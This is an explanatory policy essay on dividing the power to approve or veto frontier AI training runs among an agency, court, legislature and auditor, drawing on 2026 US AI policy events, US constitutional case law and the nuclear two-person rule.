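# Requiring several branches of government to approve frontier AI training

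## Why divide the power to approve or stop large AI training runs

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, are produced by a small number of very large training runs. A government that can permit or forbid those runs can influence which models exist and who builds them. Requiring several branches of government to approve frontier AI training would divide this power among an executive agency, a court, a legislative body and an auditor, so that none of them could authorize or block a large run alone. The proposal responds to the concern that whoever regulates AI might misuse that power.

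### How chips give a government control

*Compute* means the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations done on those chips. A *training run* is the long computation that produces a model. The developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network, and the chips adjust the network's internal numbers (its *parameters*) to improve its outputs. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (*FLOP*), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers.

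A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^25 FLOP. An AI chip of the 2023 generation sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month.

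*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute a good point of control. Thousands of chips in one data center draw so much power that they are hard to hide. Physical chips can be kept from people, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Officials can measure compute. And a few companies dominate key steps in designing and making the chips, so a government has few places to watch. The paper also lists limits of the approach: algorithms and hardware improve, some narrow models are dangerous at small scale, and controls give people a reason to evade them. A power to approve or stop large training runs would apply mostly to frontier models.

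A *compute veto* is the power to stop a large training run by withholding permission to use the chips. An *approving body* is an institution whose approval counts toward authorizing a run, and *concurrence* is agreement by a required number of these bodies before the run may start. If one agency holds the whole veto, whoever controls that agency can block a rival's model or approve an ally's. The most serious case is a *self-coup*, in which a leader who lawfully holds office seizes unlawful power. A leader planning one might want only loyalists to have capable AI.

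### What control by one branch looked like in 2026

Events in the United States in the summer of 2026 partly illustrate why this power might be divided. In April, the AI developer Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, then suggested a licensing system modeled on drug approval. Technology companies and other parts of the White House pushed back.

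The executive order President Trump issued on June 2 was much milder. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, down from 90 in a leaked draft. The order also specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The CSIS analysts doubted that the order would change much, since most major developers already had agreements with the Commerce Department to test models before release.

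Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power. It applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a letter citing national security, the department told the company to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic had shut off both models by June 13 for every customer, not just foreign nationals.

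The same month, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26 but made clear it would have preferred a wider one. The Commerce Department's testing center examined the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The administration approved the release in early July, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. The restriction on Anthropic's models has since ended too.

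These measures concerned access and release. Both companies had already trained their models, and the government withheld no chips from anyone. A compute veto would come earlier and restrict developers more, because a developer barred from releasing a model can still use it in-house.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing. It concedes that no single step created a license and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But after the Commerce Department had forced one company's models off the market, the center argues, a request to the next company was "voluntary" in name only, and the president had gained control over releases without explicit authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary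 framework in early August and declined to publish it. Without public rules, the center says, a president could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own. These examples are hypothetical, and the center offers no evidence that either has happened.

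The White House rejects the description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide timing and scope, and pointed to the disclaimer in the June 2 order. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that in late September the president brought technology executives together to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. The official position had therefore not changed by then.

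The disclaimer is weaker support than the official suggested. Its wording only rules out reading one section of one order as a grant of licensing power. It doesn't affect powers the government has from other sources, such as export control. But the center's account of why OpenAI complied is partly guesswork. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The same source, though, said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, which sounds a lot like permission. Settling the question would require knowing what the government would have done if OpenAI had gone ahead anyway, and nobody outside the administration knows that.

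Two White House offices made the request, the Commerce Department wrote the letter to Anthropic, and the department's testing center did the tests. The June order also gave the White House chief of staff a role in deciding which models the voluntary framework covers. All of these offices are in the executive branch. Requiring approval from several of them is a weak check on the president, who can dismiss most of the officials involved.

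### A permit from a single department

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House), which would apply to AI training itself. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks or AI capable of planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity.

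For systems short of that, the bill would set up a permit process. Work on "advanced" AI would stop at once and stay paused until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 training operations, about the size of the run worked out above. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before development and get the department's final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A new board would supply scientific and technical advice.

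A developer would thus face the same department at three points, and its head would have great discretion. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the secretary's office would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could move the threshold as the technology changed. AI labs would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. The worst offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

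In the process that Roll Call and Wilkins describe, the department alone decides whether to approve a training run. Congress would have written the law and could amend it. The Senate would presumably confirm the secretary, as it does other Cabinet members, and a company that the department turned down could presumably sue, as companies can over most federal agency decisions. These are the ordinary checks on any US department. They can be slow, and under them a run can start without the consent of a court or legislature.

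The bill's breadth makes it riskier to leave so much to one office. Apart from the permit process, no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors said in their press release that current models automate such research. If that reading is right, the leading developers would be in breach on the day the law took effect, and much would depend on whom the government chose to prosecute. Reason is a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, but its argument here relies on the sponsors' own words.

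In September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Wilkins described it as gaining momentum with an incoming Democratic majority, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it.

### Giving several parties a vote

In a 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues described an alternative to a single decider. They listed "preventing risky training runs via multiparty control" as one of four ways to use compute to enforce rules on AI, alongside physical limits on networking chips together, remote enforcement through the hardware, and what they called digital norm enforcement. Under multiparty control, several parties hold digital votes or vetoes over the compute that a risky run needs, and the run cannot start until enough of them consent.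 The parties could be different countries or institutions within one country. The domestic version could include a court, a legislature and an auditor alongside an agency. It is unclear how well today's chips could enforce such a vote.

The paper describes possible mechanisms more than it argues for them. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutions, say they disagree significantly about which of these would be desirable at all. They also list centralization and concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute.

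That warning applies to multiparty control as well, because anyone who holds a veto can demand something in return for not using it. A legislative committee might hold up a run until the developer agreed to build a data center in a particular district, or an auditor might favor a past or future client. Splitting the compute veto reduces what any one holder can achieve alone, but it also increases the number of holders who can make such demands. The paper's general advice is to leave small-scale compute alone, to use advance controls only for risks that justify them, and to attach "substantive and procedural safeguards" to every control. Concurrence could be one such safeguard, though it would also need safeguards.

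In the American debate of 2026, the Center for American Progress proposed checks of another type. It accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but would subject that power to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. Under the center's plan, the other branches become involved only after the executive moves to restrict a model, so they would have no check on an executive that let a dangerous run go ahead.

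### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A scheme for approving training runs can fail by authorizing a run that should have been stopped (*wrongful approval*) or by stopping one that should have been authorized (*wrongful refusal*). Either failure can be an honest mistake or an abuse. For example, a corrupt agency might approve a reckless run by a political ally and refuse a careful one by a critic.

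Each of the 2026 proposals focuses on one of these errors. The safeguards that the Center for American Progress wants mainly guard against wrongful refusal, since they apply to attempts to restrict a model. The Sanders–Casar bill mainly guards against wrongful approval, with its immediate pause, charters and prison terms, and it gives a single department the power to refuse. Requiring several branches to concur is meant to limit both errors, but the two aims conflict. Each additional approval that the law requires makes a dangerous run less likely to go ahead, because one more body would have to approve it wrongly, but also gives one more body the chance to block a good run.

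Wrongful refusals are also harder to detect afterwards than wrongful approvals, which may cause visible harm, because no one can show what an unbuilt model would have done. Both errors are more likely when officials decide before training, with only the developer's plan, the expected FLOP and the record of earlier models to go on, than they were in the summer of 2026, when officials had a finished GPT-5.6 to test. No country has yet required several branches of government to approve a training run in advance, so there is no data on how often either error would occur under such a scheme.

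## What the two-person rule for nuclear weapons can and cannot teach

The best-known case of divided control over something dangerous is the *two-person rule* for nuclear weapons. The US military doesn't let any officer launch a nuclear missile alone. A second qualified person has to be present and agree. Because each person holds a key, the rule resembles concurrence on a small scale. It is a fairly good model of how to enforce a decision, but much less useful as a model of how to make one.

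### How a Minuteman crew launches a missile

The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles, called Minutemen, in underground silos. Two officers, a commander and a deputy, control ten of these missiles from a buried capsule that nobody may enter alone. The National Park Service's *Missileers* describes the routine. At the start of a shift, each officer puts a padlock on a metal box that holds two launch keys. The crew also takes over a card with the day's secret code. A launch order would arrive as a coded radio message, and both officers would have to agree that it was authentic. Each would then open one padlock, take a key and strap into a seat at a separate console. The commander would count down, and they would turn their keys at the same moment. The two switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, so one person can't turn both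 at once.

The two officers in a launch capsule together cast only one vote. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that five crews share each squadron of 50 missiles and that a launch takes votes from two crews. Two officers who conspired in one capsule would therefore still need a second crew's vote.

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that stops the people who have the weapon from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for US weapons in Europe in 1962. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), the historian Alex Wellerstein says one worry behind them was that a couple of American guards held the keys to the missiles at a base in Turkey, and the host country needed only to overpower them. Early versions were simple combination locks, some with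 a five-number sequence so that two people could each know only part of it. The most recent type takes a 12-digit code and disables the weapon after several wrong entries. Minuteman crews don't keep the codes that unlock their missiles, which Knight-Boyle explains come with the launch order.

Both measures guard against an insider who is unstable, bribed or under threat. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a second person in the capsule could notice erratic behavior or sabotage, and the officers carried sidearms and were authorized to shoot to prevent an unauthorized launch.

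### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force rescue pilot who had served in Vietnam, was training as a launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He later told Radiolab that he was "very satisfied with the checks and balances at the crew member level", but a class discussion of pre-emptive strikes unsettled him. His instructors had explained the checks on the people who turned the keys, but none on the president who would give the order. He asked about this after class, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he wanted to know how a crew member could tell that an order was lawful and came from a sane president.

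Hering wrote in his letter that he would turn his key if ordered to, but with "a conflict of conscience". The Air Force pulled him out of training about six days before graduation. At a Board of Inquiry, according to Slate, it maintained that the answer to his question was beyond his "need to know", and it discharged him in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to launch, which Hering denied. Such conditions would have given the Air Force a more ordinary reason to drop him.

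The president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order a nuclear launch, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The command center uses a code on a card to confirm that the caller is the president. When the order reaches a launch capsule, the crew has "effectively no context" for it, in Knight-Boyle's words, and so cannot judge whether it is lawful.

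Senior officers at the command center and at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, are better placed to judge a launch order because they would know whether an attack was under way. They also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he couldn't imagine them simply complying. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Officials have also improvised checks. In 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to clear any launch order with him or the secretary of state first, although he had no legal authority to stop one.

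According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, past reforms aimed to prevent launches that the president had not authorized, whereas current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. A scheme for AI training could likewise block unauthorized training runs without preventing the misuse of official approval. For example, a data center might correctly verify that an approval came from the responsible agency after one faction had captured that agency.

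### Crew members and branches of government

The two officers in a missile launch capsule have separate padlocks and keys, but the same service trains and pays them, and the same chain of command sends them both the same order. Requiring both to act protects against one officer going wrong, since the other probably won't go wrong in the same way on the same day. It doesn't protect against a bad order from above, which gives both officers the same reason to turn their keys, and adding more officers under the same command wouldn't help.

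*How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018) contains the closest proposal to a system with branches of government as keyholders. A launch would require an order from the president and the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House, neither of whom the president can fire. The paper compares this with a plan by the security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, in which the secretary of defense would certify that an order to strike first really came from the president and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. It objects that a president could fire both of those officials, and then their replacements, until someone agreed.

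That is still a modest standard of independence, because the vice president ran alongside the president and the Speaker often belongs to the president's party. But even this standard would rule out letting another executive office, such as the Commerce Department, give the second approval for AI training.

Air Force missile crews are poor models for a court or a legislature because they are trained to carry out launch orders, and a judge equally committed to granting the government's applications would be useless as a check. Trainees go through 25 to 30 simulator sessions, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016), and the National Park Service reports that working crews returned for training and evaluation once or twice a month. The Department of Defense has described the crews as "100 percent committed" to launching if the order comes, as their job requires.

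Branches of government would have more time to review a large training run than a president might have to order a nuclear launch. Some analysts estimate that a president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide, and the former CIA director Michael Hayden has described the launch system as "designed for speed and decisiveness". The usual objection to requiring a second person's approval is delay, and a CSIS brief on nuclear command records the concern that limiting the president's authority could slow a response and weaken deterrence. Gronlund and colleagues reply that the government already tracks everyone in the line of succession and could usually reach two of them in time, and that the president could act alone if it couldn't. By contrast, developers prepare a large training run well in advance, and it then occupies the chips for weeks, so a court or a committee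 could hold a hearing before it starts.

The branches approving a training run would need that time because they would need far more information than a launch crew receives. A launch order is reportedly about 150 characters long and carries the chosen strike plan, the launch time and the codes. That is enough to authenticate the order but far too little to evaluate it. To judge a training run, an approving body would need the developer's plan, the test results from earlier models and staff who can understand both. It could be refused that information on "need to know" grounds, as Hering was. If an agency classified its evidence and showed a court only its conclusion, the court could do little more than check that the agency's signature was real.

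Judgment also produces more disagreement than authentication. Two honest officers who compare a message with the same code should nearly always agree, and if they don't, one of them has probably made a mistake. When two institutions assess whether a model is safe to train, they may well disagree even if both are honest, and their disagreement doesn't imply that either made a mistake.

Proposals to let other officials veto a president's nuclear launch order have moved from checking the order toward sharing in the decision. Under the 2018 version, the two officials could veto a launch because the president was unfit to give the order or because the attack was unlawful. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2020), a fact sheet adapted from it, adds that either official could veto a launch they thought "unwise", which gives them a share in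 the decision itself. This invites an objection that Knight-Boyle raises against plans that rely on cabinet officials, that letting unelected people veto an elected president's decision is a constitutional and democratic problem. The constitutional objection is probably weaker for AI training, where Congress could write the licensing law and no one is directing troops, but the democratic objection applies to any unelected auditor with a veto.

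### The second key as a veto

Under a two-of-two rule, nothing happens unless both holders agree. Neither can act alone, and for the same reason either can block alone.

Launch officers' power to block a missile launch is a side effect of the two-person rule, and the Air Force has removed most of it by design. Two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its missiles, so the system can work around a refusal much as it would an equipment failure. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the squadron's ten launch officers could refuse and the missiles would still fly, provided the other four made up two full crews.

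If an agency and a legislature each held one key, there would be no spare crews to outvote them, and refusing would be part of their job. Dividing the compute veto is meant to keep any one body from authorizing or blocking a run alone, but a two-of-two rule prevents only sole authorization. A president who controlled the agency could not approve an ally's run without the legislature, but could still stop a rival's. Requiring fewer approvals than there are approving bodies, such as two of three, would keep any one body from blocking a run alone, but would also make approval easier.

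### What carries over to AI training

The best argument for the analogy is that no US missile crew has launched without authorization in more than sixty years of round-the-clock shifts. The rule is simple enough for crews to rehearse until it is routine, and it relies on padlocks and launch keys set 12 feet apart as well as on good character. Knight-Boyle, who has many criticisms of the president's sole authority to order a launch, rates the chance of an accidental or unauthorized launch as extremely low. Someone designing an AI scheme could reasonably argue that a crude rule is worth having if it reliably stops one corrupt insider, even if it does not constrain a president.

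The rule's record is a little weaker than it sounds. According to the Slate article, Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a campaigner against nuclear weapons, said he had worked out how to launch his missiles without authorization. Blair also said that the Air Force had set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros and kept it there until 1977 because it feared not having the codes when it needed them. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable a missile. Submarine crews kept some technical ability to launch without a code from outside until 1997. Nobody has published a count of attempts, so we can't tell from the absence of unauthorized launches how many the rule prevented.

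The permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, offers a useful principle, that the people who possess a dangerous thing should not also be the ones who authorize its use. For AI, the developer or data center would have the chips, and someone else would have to give permission, perhaps through a digital signature that the chips check. But these locks also concentrated power by taking control away from foreign hosts and local commanders and giving it to whoever issued the codes. A single office that issued licenses for training runs would hold the same power, so the approving bodies would have to split the code among themselves, as pairs of people did with the old five-number combinations.

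If Bruce Blair was right that the unlock codes for Minuteman missiles were set to all zeros, people who fear a lock will slow them down may quietly disable it. Someone other than the operator, such as an auditor, should therefore test that the lock still works.

Under the Union of Concerned Scientists' plan for a check on the president's power to order a nuclear attack, the president picks the attack option and two other officials only approve or veto it, without negotiating a joint plan. Approving bodies could likewise vote yes or no on a training run whose size, purpose and location the developer had already fixed. They could still bargain before the developer applied, but nobody could add conditions at the last moment.

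The literal two-person rule would be most useful inside each approving body. After a court or agency has decided, an official has to release its approval, and the only thing left to check is that the approval is genuine. Two people should have to release it together, so that bribing one clerk or stealing one password is not enough to issue an approval the institution never gave.

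## Choosing the approving bodies: agency, court, legislature and auditor

Unlike the two officers in a missile capsule, an agency, a court, a legislature and an auditor are not interchangeable. They know different things and work at different speeds, and a constitution lets each approve or refuse only in certain legal forms. These restrictions matter as much as competence, because judges may strike down a scheme that gives a body a vote it can't lawfully cast. They are especially strict in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

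### The agency and the president

An agency is the obvious body to start with because it is the most likely of the four to have engineers who can assess a training plan, staff with security clearances, and a routine for deciding many similar applications. It could test a developer's earlier models, inspect the data center and check that the planned run matched the application. It would approve a run by issuing a license under standards set by Congress. If it refused, it would give reasons that the developer could challenge in court.

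Congress would first have to give an agency the power to approve training runs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how AI licensing would fare in US courts, argues that the *major questions doctrine* would require a new statute. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also regard slow procedure as the largest obstacle to licensing, since agencies may write rules more slowly than AI advances. Slow procedure would mainly delay changes to the standards. Once the standards exist, an agency could probably decide on a single run within weeks, especially if it already knew the developer.

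It is harder to say whether an agency's vote is separate from the president's. From 1935, the Supreme Court's decision in *Humphrey's Executor* allowed Congress to create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. Such a commission would have been a natural choice for AI licensing. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. But in March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members without alleging any such cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

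The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be free to fire officers who exercise presidential power. He noted that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. An AI licensing agency would do at least the first two. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes a broader statement from the opinion, that an agency exercises executive power whenever it executes "a congressional mandate against private parties". Refusing a company permission to train a model almost certainly fits that description.

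The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *A President Unbound*, in the California Law Review, reports that on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld a preliminary injunction against the firing of Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors. The Court's justification was that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of two early national banks that presidents never fully controlled. An AI agency founded in the 2020s could hardly claim such a history. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the ruling could be used against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and is one of the closer existing models for an AI licensing body.

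A designer should therefore count an executive agency's vote as the president's vote. In practice, the president's control is a little weaker than this implies, because firing people hurts a president politically and the Senate has to confirm replacements for senior officials. Congress can also still write procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a *quorum* (a minimum number of members who must be present) and a supermajority for decisions.

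Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to license a run. No run could start without a minority vote. But the president could fire both minority members, as happened at the FTC. The remaining three could not cast four votes, so the commission could license nothing until the Senate confirmed replacements. The four-vote rule would still stop the president from pushing through an ally's run, but it would not protect a rival's run, because the president's three members could vote against that one application and leave it with at most two votes.

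One reason Roberts gave for keeping executive power in one person's hands is that voters then know whom to blame, whereas dividing power blurs this. His reasoning also counts against concurrence in general. If three bodies approved a training run that went badly, each could blame the others. This is a real drawback, and a good reason to make every approving body publish its own signed decision. The objection isn't decisive, since the Constitution itself divides lawmaking among the House, the Senate and the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a case about an auditor's powers, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted "conflicts, confusion, and discordance" as an inherent result of dividing power.

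### The legislature

A legislature is poorly equipped to evaluate a training plan but better at deciding how much risk the public should accept in exchange for a more capable model. Its members answer to voters, and the minority party has an incentive to look for favoritism. But it is slow, has too few technical staff, and does much of its work in public, which is a problem when the evidence is classified.

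US law forbids the simplest rule, which would let a committee or a single chamber of Congress vote each application up or down. In the leading case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the House of Representatives could not vote on its own to reverse the Attorney General's suspension of a man's deportation, even though the immigration statute allowed it. The vote changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, which made it lawmaking, and a law has to pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or veto. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in only a few cases: the House can impeach, and the Senate can try impeachments, confirm appointments and approve treaties. Approving AI training is not one of these exceptions. A vote by both chambers that bypassed the president would presumably fail for the same reason.

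Congress can instead ban large training runs by statute, then pass further statutes to lift the ban for individual runs or classes of runs. If Congress does nothing, a run can't go ahead, so either chamber can block it by not voting.

A fast-track joint resolution could make the approving votes quicker. A joint resolution has the force of a statute and passes in the same way, but special rules can force a prompt vote. As the Supreme Court described in *Bowsher*, the 1985 deficit law at issue had a similar procedure as a fallback. A temporary joint committee had five days to report a resolution with the proposed spending cuts, and both chambers then had to vote on it without amendments. If it passed, it went to the president to sign. For AI training, such rules would stop a committee chair from keeping an application from a vote, and the ban on amendments would make it harder to add a demand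 for a data center in someone's district. Each chamber can change its own rules, though, so a prompt vote is guaranteed only as long as the majority wants to keep the requirement.

Notify-and-wait is much weaker. The agency tells Congress that it intends to license a run and waits for, say, 60 days, after which the license takes effect unless Congress has passed a law to stop it. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court noted that it had already approved a "report and wait" provision for court rules, and that Congress had used this technique in 1973 to delay and later revise proposed rules of evidence. Congress would find it harder to stop a training run. The president's own agency would already have approved the run, so the president would probably veto any law to stop it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress would gain information and time to object, but little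 power to block the run.

The president's signature is also a problem under a default ban. Unless Congress can override a veto, a statute approving a run needs that signature, so Congress's approval requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree. Suppose the law requires approval from any two of an agency, Congress and a court. A president who wants to stop a rival's run can tell the agency to refuse and then veto the approving statute. That leaves only the court's approval, so the president can block the run alone, which the two-of-three rule was supposed to prevent.

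Congress could reduce this problem by approving classes of runs in advance for a limited time. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Chadha* that Congress may put time limits on the powers it grants. Congress could, for example, authorize licenses for runs up to a certain size for one year, after which the authority would lapse unless Congress renewed it. The president would still sign or veto each renewal, but the renewal would cover all developers together, so it would be harder to single out a rival.

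Congress has also tried approving individual cases, and it went badly. Before 1940, a deportable immigrant could stay in the country lawfully only if Congress passed a private bill. Representative Martin Dies complained in 1937 that the House had spent five and a half hours on four such bills without settling any of them. From 1948, both chambers had to approve every suspension of deportation that the Attorney General proposed. Within a year, the House Judiciary Committee concluded that this was unworkable because there were many thousands of cases a year. If the threshold for approval is high, there would be far fewer training runs to review, but each would need much more study than a deportation file.

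### O'Keefe's plan for congressional approval

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) sets out the closest worked model of a legislature approving AI systems one at a time, though it covers the government's own use of AI rather than training. O'Keefe worries that an AI system doing the work of a whole department might obey every unlawful order, whereas soldiers and civil servants can refuse.

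Under the plan, Congress would name certain *Protected Use Cases* and ban AI in them by default. These might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To lift the ban for a particular system, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its test results, who could use it and which later changes would be allowed. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary statute permitting only that deployment. The statute could expire after a set time, or become void if the government broke its terms. Officials who willfully violated the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

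O'Keefe would have Congress preapprove classes of systems that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI. Congress would also exempt testing and development, because a department can't propose a specific system until it has built and tried one.

Congress would need its own experts to judge these proposals, and O'Keefe argues that it should not depend on information from executive bodies. The plan includes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan staff. The office would have cleared staff and secure computers for examining classified systems. This may be the most useful part of the plan for a scheme to approve training, since it would make it harder for an agency to turn Congress away on the "need to know" grounds that the Air Force used with Harold Hering.

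Much of the rest would also carry over. Congress could ban training runs above a threshold by default and preapprove runs that were smaller or produced only narrow models. But the testing exemption would have to be limited to small trial runs. Under O'Keefe's proposal, Congress can examine a nearly finished system and its test results only because development needs no approval. If training itself needed approval, a broad exemption for "testing" could exempt the very development the ban is meant to control. A training ban would also bind private companies, which can claim constitutional rights that a government department doesn't have.

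O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked and polarized Congress may be a bad place to send complex technical decisions, but thinks that automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous. This reply is more convincing for government deployment than for private training. Human prosecutors can carry on with their work if Congress can't agree on an AI system for them, but a deadlock over a training run prevents the model from being trained at all.

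### The court

Judges are good at deciding whether evidence meets a legal standard. Federal judges appointed under Article III of the Constitution hold office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, so the president can't fire them for refusing to approve a training run. They know little about machine learning and would have to rely on expert witnesses, but they can examine classified evidence in private. Their speed varies widely. A judge can approve a search warrant within hours, but the challenge to the 1985 deficit law took about seven months, even though a congressman sued within hours of the signing and the Supreme Court expedited the case.

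Article III of the US Constitution limits federal judges to *cases* and *controversies*, meaning real disputes in which someone has something at stake. They can't advise the government on whether a plan is wise, so a law that simply had a court decide whether a training run should go ahead would probably be struck down. Yet judges routinely approve warrants, usually after hearing only from the government. The common justifications are that the practice is very old, that the judge applies a fixed standard to sworn evidence, and that the person searched can often contest the warrant later. A special federal court has approved secret surveillance for foreign intelligence on a similar basis since the late 1970s.

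Approval of a training run could take the same form. Congress would ban runs above a threshold unless a court approved them, and would list what an applicant had to prove. The list might include the maximum FLOP, the results of specified safety tests on the developer's previous model, and the security measures protecting the new one from theft. The developer would file sworn evidence, and the agency would support or oppose the application. If the agency supported it, the court would appoint an opposing advocate with a security clearance, access to the same evidence and a right to appeal. The judge would then rule in writing on only the listed points.

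*Chadha* gives this design some support. The immigration service agreed with Chadha that the House's veto was unconstitutional, which raised the objection that the two sides had no real dispute. The Supreme Court answered that the service would still have deported him unless a court stopped it, so the ruling had consequences. The appeals court had also invited both chambers of Congress to defend the veto. In a training case, the developer would likewise remain barred from training without a court order, even if the agency supported it, and the appointed advocate would argue against approval. The parallel isn't exact, because Chadha was fighting an order against him, while a developer would be asking for new permission. Courts haven't ruled on a scheme like this, and a designer should expect a serious legal challenge.

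The wording of the standard would matter a great deal in that challenge. The Court listed a lack of "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" and the need for a prior policy choice among the signs that a question is unfit for judges. A judge could decide whether a model had failed a required test of its ability to help make biological weapons, but whether the country is ready for a more capable model is a question for politicians.

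A more conventional design would leave licensing to the agency, let anyone harmed by a decision sue, and suspend the license until the court ruled. This works well when the agency refuses a license, because the developer has a clear loss to sue over. When the agency approves one, it is hard to identify anyone who has been injured, because the model doesn't exist yet. In *Bowsher*, the Supreme Court found that union members had standing because they stood to lose a scheduled increase in benefits. People who feared a future AI system would struggle to show such a concrete injury. Ordinary judicial review would therefore correct wrongful refusals much more reliably than wrongful approvals.

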